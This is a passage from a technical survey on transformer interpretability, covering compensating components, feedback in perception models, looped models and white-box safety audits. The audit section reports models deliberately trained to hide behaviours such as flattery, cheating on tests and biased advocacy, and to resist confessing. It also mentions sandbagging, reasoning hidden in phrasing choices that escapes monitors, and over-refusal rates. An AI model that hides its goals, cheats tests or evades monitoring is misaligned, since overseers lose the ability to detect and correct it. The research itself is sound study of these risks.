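In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that backups are already active in the intact model, rather than switching on when something is missing. A later component, they say, counteracts the signal from an earlier one in proportion to its strength. When the signal is weakened, the later component counteracts it less, which looks like repair.

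They tested this on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one detail, such as the city where a landmark stands. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that strongly supported the right verdict, then varied the core's signal by degrees, which they call doses. A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value for the partner statement.

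Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner. The halfway point is 4. For the true statement, a dose of 0 sets the neuron to 4 and a dose of −1 sets it to 2. Zero ablation, which sets the neuron to 0, is therefore a dose of −2. It replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" that is stronger than the one the false statement produces. For the false statement, zero ablation is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the signal already there.

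Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later components contributed to the right verdict at each dose. They found that the contribution E of a component follows a straight line:

E = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core's signal is neutral, and γ, its gain, is how strongly it responds to that signal. A component with a negative gain is a counterweight, and one with a positive gain is a relay. For example, a counterweight with an own contribution of 1 and a gain of −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, so it works against the right verdict. If a researcher neutralises the core, setting the dose to 0, it contributes +1. The researcher would see an improvement of 3 and might call the component a backup, even though its gain is still −3.

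The team examined 81 directions in which later neurons, heads or MLPs write to the residual stream. Of these, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero; 52 of those were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half doses with a typical error of 9 per cent of each component's range. The model's weights alone partly predicted the size of the gain, which tended to be larger when the direction a component reads was better aligned with the direction the core writes (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82).

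Ahmad and colleagues chose these directions because they raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "lie" and "wrong", so the proportion of counterweights among other components could be quite different. They also studied only one task, and the line holds only between doses of 1 and −1.

Reversing the core's signal reduced the total margin for true and false statements by 53 to 57 per cent, and the paper concludes that these one or two neurons carry over half of the verdict. This may overstate their importance, because reversal both removes the core's support for the right answer and adds support for the wrong one. A neuron that determined the verdict by itself would score 200 per cent on this measure, because reversing it would turn every right verdict into an equally confident wrong one. If the effect is proportional to the change in the signal, neutralising the core would reduce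 the margin by only about a quarter, which is still a large effect for one or two neurons.

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the backup behavior Wang's team reported was the release of an opposition that existed before anything was removed. "Opposition" can be misleading for heads like the backups, which as a group raise the score of the right name even in the intact model. Their negative gain means only that they raise it less when the name movers' signal is strong.

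The success of conditional co-ablation doesn't count against this view. The methods it outperformed measure one component at a time, whereas a gain describes how one component responds to another, so they could miss a large gain even if it were always present. Conditional co-ablation may also miss some of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues describe, because it looks for components whose effects grow in size. A counterweight whose effect goes from −2 to +1 has changed by 3 in favour of the right answer, but its effect has shrunk in size, so it would probably rank low.

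### A behaviour with no compact backup

Some behaviours seem to have no such backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) examines how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. After "The bridge was inspected by the", the next word is likely to name a person, such as "engineer". After "The bridge was flooded by the", it is more likely to name a thing, such as "storm". In GPT-2 small and three models with three to four billion parameters, the researchers compared the average scores of several hundred nouns of each kind.

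Punzo and colleagues ranked the connections between components rather than whole heads. In Qwen 3 4B, 1.74 per cent of the connections were enough to reproduce 85 per cent of the difference between the two kinds of sentence, while in the other models it took 7 to 13 per cent. Removing the top 20 connections left less than a tenth of the difference in every model, and removing other sets of 20 did far less damage. They then removed the important connections and searched again for a circuit that could do the same job, but found no strong backup.

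GPT-2 small therefore has effective backups for indirect objects but apparently none for this choice. One reason may be where the important connections are. The connection from the input to the first layer's MLP was among the most important, and deleting GPT-2's first layer ruins almost all its predictions. Later components can't easily replace information that never reached them, whereas the name movers act near the end of the network, on information that other heads can also read.

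The search could also have missed a backup in which hundreds of components each compensated slightly, because it looked for a strong replacement circuit. Punzo and colleagues describe their circuits as more spread out than the one for indirect objects. They also searched only among sentences that the models got right, about half of the total, so the results don't show how the models handle the rest.

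### Telling a switch from a slope

Both sides agree that a transformer's weights stay the same after an ablation, so the remaining dispute is about the shape of the response. If the backup heads are recruited, their contribution should stay at its normal level as the name mover heads' signal weakens, then rise once that signal has fallen far enough. If they are counterweights, their contribution should rise linearly as soon as the signal starts to weaken.

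An experiment on GPT-2 small could distinguish a gradual response in the backup heads from a switch. The researcher would reduce the name movers' signal from normal to neutral in, say, twenty small steps, holding normalisation fixed and measuring each backup head at every step. In Gong and colleagues' figures, the backups' combined contribution rises from 0.57 with the name movers intact to 1.68 with them completely removed. If complete removal is equivalent to a neutral signal, the contribution halfway would be about 1.13 for a linear response, but still 0.57 for a switch that needs a greater loss.

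The researcher would have to examine heads and prompts separately, because averaging can make an abrupt change look gradual. Suppose a head switches on abruptly as the dose falls, but at different doses for different prompts, spread evenly between 1 and 0. At a dose of 0.75, it is on for a quarter of the prompts, and at 0.5 for half of them. Its average contribution then rises in a straight line, although it doesn't do so on any single prompt. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines for the true-or-false task to averages over roughly 500 to 600 pairs of statements, so those lines don't rule out abrupt switching. When Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers, the backups' response grew steadily, but that result is also an average, over eight heads and many prompts.

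Predicting the outcome from small changes would be a stricter test. The researcher could measure how each head responds as the dose falls from 1 to 0.9, extend that line to 0 and compare the prediction with the head's response to complete removal. If the predictions are accurate on individual prompts, the compensation was already measurable in the intact model. If a head barely responds to the small change but responds strongly to complete removal, it is a backup of the kind that Gong and colleagues' proof describes. The answer could differ between heads, since three of the ten that Ahmad and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small did not follow their law. The experiment would need little computing power, because the model is small enough for Gong and colleagues' main tests to run on an ordinary CPU.

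## Feedback and recurrence in minds and language models

When researchers ablate an attention head in GPT-2 small, only later components can compensate, because the earlier layers have already run. In Farah's networks, damage could affect any connected unit, because the units sent signals in both directions. Experiments on reading single letters provide some of the best-known evidence that the mind also sends information backwards.

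### Letters inside words

In 1969, Gerald Reicher found that people identify a letter more accurately inside a word than in a random string or alone, which psychologists call the word-superiority effect. In a test like his, WORK flashes on a screen, a jumbled pattern replaces it, and the experimenter asks whether the last letter was D or K. Both letters make a word, so the first three letters don't give the answer away. In a 1973 experiment by James Johnston and McClelland, people chose correctly 80 per cent of the time for letters in words and 65 per cent for letters surrounded by number signs.

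McClelland and Rumelhart (1981), in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, explained the effect with a network that has nodes for visual features, letters and words. Active letters excite the words that contain them, active words excite their letters in return, and rival words suppress one another.

In their main example, a reader sees WORK but picks up only some of the lines in the last letter, which would fit either K or R. On each cycle, a node with activation a and a positive input changes by

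change = (1 − a) × input − 0.07 × a

The last term is decay, which pulls the node back towards zero. Each detected feature adds 0.005 to a letter's input, and a word adds 0.30 times its own activation. Suppose ten features fit both letters, K and R have both reached 0.20, and "work" has reached 0.10. One cycle then looks like this:

| | K | R |
|---|---|---|
| Input from features | 0.050 | 0.050 |
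| Input from "work" | 0.030 | 0 |
| Growth, 0.8 × total input | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Decay, 0.07 × 0.20 | −0.014 | −0.014 |
| New activation | 0.250 | 0.226 |

K is now slightly ahead, although the visual evidence for both letters is equal. In the same cycle, the letters strengthen "work", so it sends more feedback to K in the next cycle and the gap widens. If "work" climbs to 0.8, K's total input is 0.29. K then levels off at 0.29 / (0.29 + 0.07), or 0.81, where its growth and decay balance, while R levels off at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.07), or 0.42. In McClelland and Rumelhart's own run, K also approached 0.8.

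In a simulation of the 1973 experiment, the network chose the correct letter 81 per cent of the time for letters in words and 66 per cent for letters among number signs. It also explained why people see letters well in invented words such as MAVE. MAVE partly activates 16 real words, including "have" and "gave", and these strengthen the letters they share with it, so the network needs no rules about which strings are pronounceable.

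This model violates the assumption of one-way flow. It also violates completion, because the letter nodes are still changing while the word nodes respond to them. Sternberg notes in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* that a later stage can reuse an earlier processor, but that doesn't make this a stage model, since letters and words change together on every cycle, with no separate second pass. Activity can also outlast the stimulus. *Interactive Activation and Competition*, a chapter on networks of this type, gives the example of two units connected in both directions, with connections twice as strong as the decay rate. If both start at 0.5 and all outside input stops, they keep each other at 0.5 indefinitely.

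The close match with the 1973 results is less impressive than it looks, because McClelland and Rumelhart searched for settings that would reproduce the results of such experiments. They also assumed that people answer from the letter level alone. If people could also use the word level when choosing an answer, words might help them answer without changing how they perceive the letters.

### Signals that return to early visual areas

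Brain recordings can show whether activity in an early area changes after later areas become active. When an image appears, signals quickly reach many visual areas, which Victor Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema call the feedforward sweep. In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000), they argue from the timing of neurons' responses that this sweep is followed by recurrent processing, in which connections within each area, and from higher areas back to lower ones, change what the neurons respond to.

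Experimenters can isolate the later influence by showing a neuron the same small patch of texture in two images, once as part of a figure and once as part of the background. Any difference in the neuron's response must then come from the rest of the image. *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks* analyses recordings made this way in mice. *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse and neuronal activity* describes the usual sequence, in which neurons first respond to the features in their own patch and are then affected by information from outside it, beginning with extra activity at the edges of the figure. Neighbouring cells in the same area could supply some of that information, so the effect alone doesn't prove feedback from higher areas.

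The later activity seems to matter for perception. *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001) reports that when monkeys failed to notice a stimulus, the part of the V1 response that normally comes after 100 milliseconds was suppressed. That finding is only a correlation, but *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex* reports an intervention in which experimenters silenced V1 in mice from 200 milliseconds after a stimulus changed, leaving the first response intact. The mice did worse, but only in sessions where they reacted slowly. Silencing V1 removes all its late activity, whatever the source, so this experiment doesn't isolate feedback either.

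Some tasks may not need the late phase. *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination* argues, also using evidence from mice, that the earliest signals in visual cortex can be enough to distinguish a target from a distractor. The evidence as a whole fits a rapid one-way sweep, followed by recurrent processing when the task leaves time for it. A diagram with only one-way arrows could be roughly right for the fastest decisions about an image but wrong for slower decisions about the same image.

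### Whether listeners need feedback

The strongest case against feedback comes from research on speech. *Lexical Feedback in the Time-Invariant String Kernel (TISK) Model* describes a standard example, the Ganong effect. When a sound is halfway between "s" and "sh", people tend to hear "s" after "ki", because "kiss" is a word and "kish" isn't. TRACE, a model that McClelland and Jeffrey Elman published in 1986, explains this by having words strengthen their own sounds, as in the example of the letter K.

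Dennis Norris, James McQueen and Anne Cutler replied in *Merging information in speech recognition* (2000) that speech recognition never needs such feedback, which can even do harm. In their alternative, listeners combine information about sounds and words only when deciding which sound they heard, and this does not change how the sound is processed.

A calculation shows why feedback might be unnecessary. Suppose the sound alone favours "sh" over "s" by 60 to 40, but after "ki" an "s" is nine times as likely as "sh". Bayes's rule multiplies the two, giving 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "s" and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "sh", so the probability of "s" is 0.36 / 0.42, or 86 per cent. A system without feedback can do this multiplication at the end. If the word level instead alters the sound level and then treats the altered sound as new evidence, the system counts the expectation twice and the probability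 of "s" rises to 98 per cent. A listener who did this would be too ready to hear a mispronounced word as a correct one.

Magnuson, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models*, tested whether feedback helps TRACE. An earlier test with 21 words had found that the model recognised about half of them faster without feedback. Magnuson's team used the model's full vocabulary of 211 words and found that it recognised 57 per cent faster with feedback, 27 per cent more slowly and the rest at the same speed. When they added noise to the input, feedback made the model both faster and more accurate. At the highest noise level, it recognised no words without feedback.

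Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2018), in *Commentary on "Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models"*, answered that feedback helps TRACE only because TRACE is not optimal to begin with. Its activations aren't probabilities. A model that applies Bayes's rule to the same noisy input already does as well as possible, so feedback can't improve it. They accept other kinds of feedback, such as feedback that helps listeners learn an unfamiliar accent, so their "never" applies only to feedback that changes the activation of sounds while someone is recognising a word.

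Both sides can be right about their own models. An optimal system wouldn't need feedback, but people may still have it, because a brain made of noisy neurons may only approximate the optimal answer and could use feedback to do so. The simulations don't settle the question either, because, as Norris and McQueen (2025) point out in *Why might there be lexical-prelexical feedback in speech recognition?*, another change to TRACE could produce the same gain in speed.

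An experiment that Elman and McClelland introduced in 1988 tests people more directly. Listeners are more likely to hear a sound between "t" and "k" as "k" after a real "s", and as "t" after "sh". The experimenter replaces the end of "Christmas" with a sound between "s" and "sh", then plays a word whose first sound is ambiguous between "tapes" and "capes". The replaced sound should affect the next one as a real "s" would if the word "Christmas" changes how listeners process it, but not if the word affects only a later decision. Norris and colleagues cite a 2009 study of this kind as evidence against feedback. Magnuson, Crinnion and colleagues still defend feedback in *Contra assertions, feedback improves word recognition*, but think the dispute may eventually be resolvable because the two sides agree on at least one diagnostic test.

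### Where a transformer has feedback

Within one token's pass through a standard transformer, nothing flows back from a later layer to an earlier one. Context can still affect how the model treats a letter or word. For example, a middle layer could recognise "work" from partial evidence, and a later layer could then favour K over R as the last letter. A context effect in a transformer therefore isn't evidence of feedback. This resembles Norris, McQueen and Cutler's account, in which word knowledge comes in after the initial processing of the input.

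Attention between positions can look like feedback, because a later token uses what the model computed for earlier ones. Write h(i, l) for the residual stream at position i after layer l, with l = 0 for the embedding. Layer l computes h(i, l) from

h(1, l − 1), h(2, l − 1), …, h(i, l − 1)

Each layer therefore reads earlier positions at its own depth, as they stood when they entered that same layer.

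A three-layer model given the prompt "The keys" processes "keys" one layer at a time. Layer 1 reads the embeddings of both words, layer 2 reads layer 1's outputs at both positions, and layer 3 reads layer 2's outputs at both positions. The model uses layer 3's output at "keys", h(2, 3), to score possible next tokens, and the software picks "are". The embedding of "are" then enters layer 1 at position 3. At this position, layer 2 reads the stored layer 1 outputs for "The" and "keys", and layer 3 reads their stored layer 2 outputs.

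No layer at position 3 receives h(2, 3), the final state at "keys". That state affects the rest of the text only through the choice of "are". If the model had given "are" a probability of 60 per cent and "were" 35 per cent, position 3 would receive the word without the percentages, though layer 3 could repeat some of the calculation from h(2, 2). The sampled token is the only route from a late layer back to an early one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it can carry at most about 16 bits (log₂ 50,000), whereas the residual stream at each position is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

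The vectors for "The" and "keys" also do not change when the model processes "are". In "The bank was muddy", the vector for "bank" never receives information from "muddy", so the model can identify which kind of bank is meant only at "muddy" or later. BERT can use later words as well as earlier ones, but its layers still run in order from first to last.

### What written reasoning adds

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose a 32-layer model that adds in layers 10 to 15 and multiplies in layers 8 to 12 has to calculate (3 + 4) × 6. It can't do both in a single pass, because the multiplying layers have already run by the time the sum is ready. If it writes "7", that token enters at layer 1 and reaches the multiplying layers on the next pass.

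Written steps also allow much longer chains of calculation. In a 32-layer model, information from the last token of the prompt passes through 32 layers before the model produces the next token. If the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the longest chain is 101 × 32 = 3,232 layers. The steps in such an answer follow the order of the tokens, which can be the reverse of the order of the layers that do the work. For example, the model can add and then multiply even if the layers that add come after the layers that multiply.

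Later positions can use the stored activations at the reasoning tokens as well as the written words, and those activations may contain information that the text leaves out. But activations can only feed into higher layers. A later position can use what layer 15 produced only from layer 16 onwards, so this hidden route runs out of layers after at most 32 steps. In a standard transformer, any longer chain of steps has to pass through a written token somewhere. The chain may still be unreadable, because a model could in principle encode a result in its choice between two harmless phrasings.

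### Models that run the same layers again

Looped models remove this limit by sending the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before choosing a token, so each loop returns thousands of numbers to the start of the block instead of a single token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) warn that moving reasoning from text into loops makes it harder to interpret and control, but they mainly study whether stages recur in each loop.

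Blayney and colleagues' main measure of mixing, the first phase of the mix, compress and refine account, is a score based on how widely each position spreads its attention. For position i, the score is the entropy of the attention weights divided by log i, the entropy's maximum value. With four tokens available, equal weights on all four give a score of 1, equal weights on two give 0.5, and all the weight on one gives 0. They averaged this score over heads and positions on 256 grade-school maths problems. They also trained probes on each layer to pick the right answer to science questions, and used the logit lens to see when the answer became readable as a prediction.

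In most of the models they studied, each layer soon settled into nearly the same mixing score on every loop, so the pattern across the block repeated. They then compared the pattern with that of an ordinary model that has no loops:

| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Correlation with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 0.81 |
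| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 0.47 |
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | −0.24 |

The two highest correlations overstate how much recurs because they include the layers before and after the loop, which run only once and make up more than half of each model's layers. Retrofitted Llama also began as an ordinary Llama model, so it could have inherited the pattern, and its loop repeats only the middle part of the sequence. Ouro is a better test because all its layers are in the loop and its developers trained it with loops from the start. Its correlation is only moderate, though it reached 0.64 on the first loop.

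The other measures support the idea that Ouro repeats a sequence of functions. The logit lens's accuracy rises towards the end of a loop, falls when the next loop begins, and rises again. Early layers seem to convert a nearly finished prediction back into a form that the middle layers can work on. Across the models in general, probes did best in the middle of the block.

Huginn is an exception, possibly because it rescales the residual stream at every layer. This rescaling prevents the very long marker vector that Queipo-de-Llano's team linked to the change between phases. When Blayney and colleagues removed the source of that vector in Retrofitted Llama, the model's pattern stopped resembling that of the ordinary model.

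### Loops that settle and loops that drift

A layer can behave the same way on every loop because the stream often settles into a cycle. Suppose a block has two layers, and the stream is a single number. The first layer turns x into x/2 + 2, and the second subtracts 1. Starting from 10, the number at the end of each loop is 6, then 4, then 3, then 2.5, and it approaches 2. The number between the layers approaches 3. Each layer's output settles at its own value, and the stream alternates between the two. Blayney and colleagues prove the general result that if a whole loop leaves the stream unchanged, each layer in it must also produce the same output on every loop.

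Three of the four models settled like this, but Ouro kept drifting. Its developers trained it with four loops, and when Blayney and colleagues ran it for many more, its mixing pattern moved away from the one it had learned. To test the cause, they trained small models that differed in how much of the stream carried over directly from one loop to the next. These models trained on at most 16 loops and were tested on up to 128. The pattern stayed in place with a carry-over of 0.25, but with a carry-over of 1 it drifted and the model's predictions got worse.

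These results are a problem for any account that ties a stage to a layer number or a percentage of depth. Ouro 1.4B runs its 24 layers four times, for a total of 96 steps. A stage at 60 per cent of the depth would fall at about step 58, which is layer 10 on its third run. But layer 10 has about the same mixing score on its other runs. In the larger Ouro 2.6B, the sequence of stages occurs twice within each loop, because its developers made its 48 layers by duplicating 24.

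A layer's position in the block is a better guide to its function, but it doesn't determine what the layer contains. In Huginn, probe accuracy rose sharply over roughly the first ten loops, although the weights were the same in each. Researchers who probe a looped model therefore have to report the loop as well as the layer. They have to do the same for ablations, because deleting layer 10 from Ouro 1.4B removes four steps, while skipping it only on the third loop removes one. Lad and colleagues used counts of prediction and suppression neurons to mark their later stages, but these counts can't distinguish loops because they depend only on the weights.

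## What safety audits learn from particular layers

Auditors can assess a model's safety by questioning it, setting it tasks, and reading its answers and any reasoning it writes out, all without examining its layers. These are black-box methods. White-box methods also use the numbers inside the model, so auditors who use them must choose which numbers to read or change.

### How auditors choose layers

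Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave an auditing agent several white-box tools for use on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 80 layers. One tool adds a steering vector, a direction meant to push the model towards some kind of behaviour. To make a vector for honesty, they took the activations for an honest answer at layer 40 and subtracted those for a dishonest one. If v is the difference, the tool changes the activations h at every position in layer 40 to

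h + 0.75v

Another tool listed the features that a sparse autoencoder found at layer 50, and one more applied the logit lens at the same layer. The last tool used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations, to interpret those at layer 40. The team tuned the steering strength and the filters on the tools' output, but kept the layers fixed. The sparse autoencoder came ready-made from the company Goodfire, which probably explains why that tool used layer 50.

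Researchers who build deception probes have chosen layers in other ways. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared layers 20, 25 and 31 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, found that the choice made little difference, and used layer 20 from then on. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) searched over layers and types of probe to find the combination that best detected lies they had prompted the model to tell. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) read six layers, spaced evenly from 30 to 90 per cent of the model's depth.

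None of these four choices depends on a staged account. An auditor can use fixed layers, search for layers or space them evenly without claiming that any layer belongs to, say, a reasoning stage. The researchers are close to official auditing, since AuditBench has co-authors at Anthropic and Natarajan's paper has co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute.

Routine monitoring depends even less on particular layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe state-of-the-art monitoring as black-box, with classifiers that read text and models that review an agent's actions and written reasoning. One of their examples is OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its own coding agents. Exceptions include probes built for Google's Gemini and a jailbreak classifier that combines activations from several layers.

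Published audits therefore rarely seem to rely on staged accounts, but companies may choose layers differently in confidential audits. Anthropic, for example, could use its researchers' division of Claude's layers into sensory, workspace and motor regions to decide which layers to examine.

### Black-box and white-box tools on the same models

To compare tools on models with known hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two versions learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The team then trained every version not to confess, using a milder method for one of each pair and a stricter method, which also penalised confessions, for the other.

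The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model using one tool and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
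| A helper that starts many of the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Much of their success came from the helper, a second model that wrote varied prompts. When the auditor used the same techniques without the helper, the success rate stayed at about 35 per cent.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. The five white-box tools averaged a 46.9 per cent success rate on these models, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. Honesty steering lowered that average by doing 11 points worse than chat. The other four tools must have averaged about 51 per cent, still far below the 86.6 per cent that the auditor reached with the best black-box tool. On models with the stricter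 training, white-box tools did nearly 4 points worse than chat.

AuditBench used each white-box tool at a single layer, so it can't show whether another layer would have worked better. But several of the failures have clearer causes than the choice of layer. Success varied with the models' training while the layers stayed the same, though a different layer might suit the models that are harder to audit.

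Some failures came from how the auditor used the evidence. One hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found a useful clue at layer 50, features related to competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

In other cases, the tools may have failed because of the prompts. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped to find it. The tools that read activations were run on 50 general prompts, which probably gave the model no reason to think it was talking to someone from Anthropic. If so, no layer would have contained much evidence of the behaviour. When the helper had the model write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the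 behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

White-box tools did have successes. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. Two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

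Tools that turn activations into English have a further weakness, which is that a reader may not notice when one claim in a description is false. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a pair of networks, one of which describes an activation vector in words while the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description. The second network, used as a stand-in for a human reader, ranked the true description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the true description above a copy with one claim made false only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is compatible with guessing because there were only 35 such comparisons.

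Denamganaï blames the training, which rewards descriptions from which the vector can be rebuilt but never rewards ruling out a near miss. The false claims he found were all about the content of the conversation, which anyone could check against the transcript. Auditors usually want to know about a model's intentions, which are harder to check.

### The search for safety layers

One idea in safety research does depend on a staged account. In 2025 Shen Li and others proposed that a group of consecutive middle layers distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and is responsible for refusals. If so, developers could protect those layers during later training, and auditors would know which layers to examine.

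Their method, SafeLayer, has two steps. Researchers first give a model harmful and harmless questions and save the vector at the last token after each layer. They compare the angle between the vectors for two harmless questions with the angle between the vectors for a harmless question and a harmful one. For example, cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.80 correspond to angles of 18 and 37 degrees, a gap of 19 degrees. The gap is almost zero in the early layers, widens quickly through the middle layers, and then levels off, which roughly locates the band.

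In the second step, researchers try to find the band's exact edges. They rescale the weights in a candidate band and count how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming, such as "How to kill a Python process?" If rescaling the band strengthens refusals, adding another safety layer to it should increase the count, while adding an irrelevant layer should dilute the effect. The count should therefore peak when the band ends in the right place.

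Li, Su and colleagues retested the method on the same four small models in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (February 2026). The first step held up well. With nine new sets of harmful questions, the gap appeared, widened and levelled off at about the same layers as before.

The second step failed. They couldn't reproduce the original counts of refusals, whether they searched for set phrases or had GPT-4 judge the answers. GPT-4's judgements agreed closely with a human's, so poor scoring is unlikely to be the reason. The upper edge also moved when they changed the set of harmless requests. In Llama 2 the peaks were at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, and in Llama 3 at layers 13, 16 and 28. Gemma's curve was too smooth for them to identify an edge. They didn't test the lower edge, because they kept it where the first step had put it.

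The two results are compatible because the angles show only where harmful and harmless questions become distinguishable, while rescaling tests which layers control refusals.

Li and colleagues also tested methods that look for smaller safety regions. Each method ranks weights, or groups of weights, by how much they contribute to safe responses, and selects the highest. To see whether it selects the same ones each time, the team ran it on ten datasets of harmful requests and calculated

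overlap = number selected by all ten / number selected by at least one

They then removed anything that was also important for harmless requests and calculated the overlap again.

| Method | What it selects | Overlap | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Individual weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Individual weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weights | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
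| NLSR | Weights in a small add-on to the model | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

They conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region that is independent of the dataset.

The overlaps are lower than one might expect partly because the measure is strict. Suppose each of ten datasets selects 100 weights, of which 80 are common to all ten and 20 are unique to that dataset. Any two selections have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67, but the overlap for all ten is 80/280, or 0.29. SNIP's overlap was also 0.29 when it selected the top 1 per cent of weights in one Llama 2 model. Ten random selections of that size would share almost no weights, so SNIP does select many of the same weights each time. The drop after removal suggests that many of these weights aren't specific to safety.

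The selections also depend on the kind of harm. When each dataset covered a single subject, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda selected more similar weights for more similar subjects. An auditor who located a region using questions about drugs could miss some of the weights involved in refusing to help with a cyberattack.

Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the methods are useless in practice. They also suggest why a region might be hard to locate. For example, its boundaries may be blurred, or other components may compensate for it, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

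### One layer at a time

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) found that refusals can depend heavily on particular layers in a model that skips layers to save computing power. They studied FlexiDepth, a version of Llama 3 8B that decides which of layers 17 to 32 to run for each token. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests, FlexiDepth gave harmful answers 41.67 per cent of the time, compared with 8.33 per cent for ordinary Llama.

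In October 2026, researchers reported a test in which they made FlexiDepth run one of its skipped layers. Without this change, the model gave harmful answers to the test prompts 50.0 per cent of the time. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 while the model read the prompt cut this to 21.9 per cent, while restoring layer 23 cut it only to 46.9 per cent. Restoring layer 32 made no difference, and restoring layer 18 only while the model wrote its answer had no effect either.

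These percentages are all multiples of 1/32, so the test may have used as few as 32 prompts. If so, the result for layer 23 would differ from the starting point by one answer, and the result for layers 18 and 20 by nine. The large difference between layers is therefore probably real, but small differences mean little.

Li and Harris also restored all the skipped layers at once, during reading, writing or both. XSTest, in the last column, is a set of harmless requests.

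| Skipped layers restored | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.67% | 12.0% |
| While reading | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| While writing | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

Running the full network while the model reads prevents most of the harmful answers but, by itself, makes the model refuse many more harmless requests. Running it while the model writes has little effect on harmful answers and reduces unnecessary refusals. The same layers therefore affect safety differently in the two phases, which a description that gives each layer a single function would miss.

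Another experiment separated recognising a harmful request from refusing it. Li and Harris trained a probe on each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and measured its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe at layer 16 scored 0.946. But of 200 harmful requests, 62 were classified as harmful by the probe at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. An auditor who had only the probe's readings could easily have concluded that the model would refuse those requests.

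Skipping or restoring a single later layer rarely reversed the outcome. Where two automatic judges agreed, 170 of 176 refusals remained refusals when one layer was skipped. Restoring a skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal.

The results fit a broad sequence in which the model recognises harm by about the middle of the network and later layers help to turn that recognition into a refusal. They fit poorly with a contiguous band in which every layer matters, since layers 18 and 20 had a large effect and layer 23 almost none. But FlexiDepth was trained to work with missing layers, so layer 18 may matter less in ordinary Llama, where all the other layers run too.

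Li and Harris's remedy, also called SafeDepth, learns from the safety of complete answers when to skip layers. It gave harmful answers to 30.21 per cent of the WildJailbreak requests, a lower rate than FlexiDepth's but more than three times that of ordinary Llama. Users would therefore learn little about the safety of either faster version from an audit of ordinary Llama.

### Different kinds of deception

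Natarajan and colleagues trained probes with pairs of instructions. They tell a model to be either honest or deceptive, then present the same true statement as its answer in both cases. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe has to rely on the instruction's effect and not on whether the finished statement is true.

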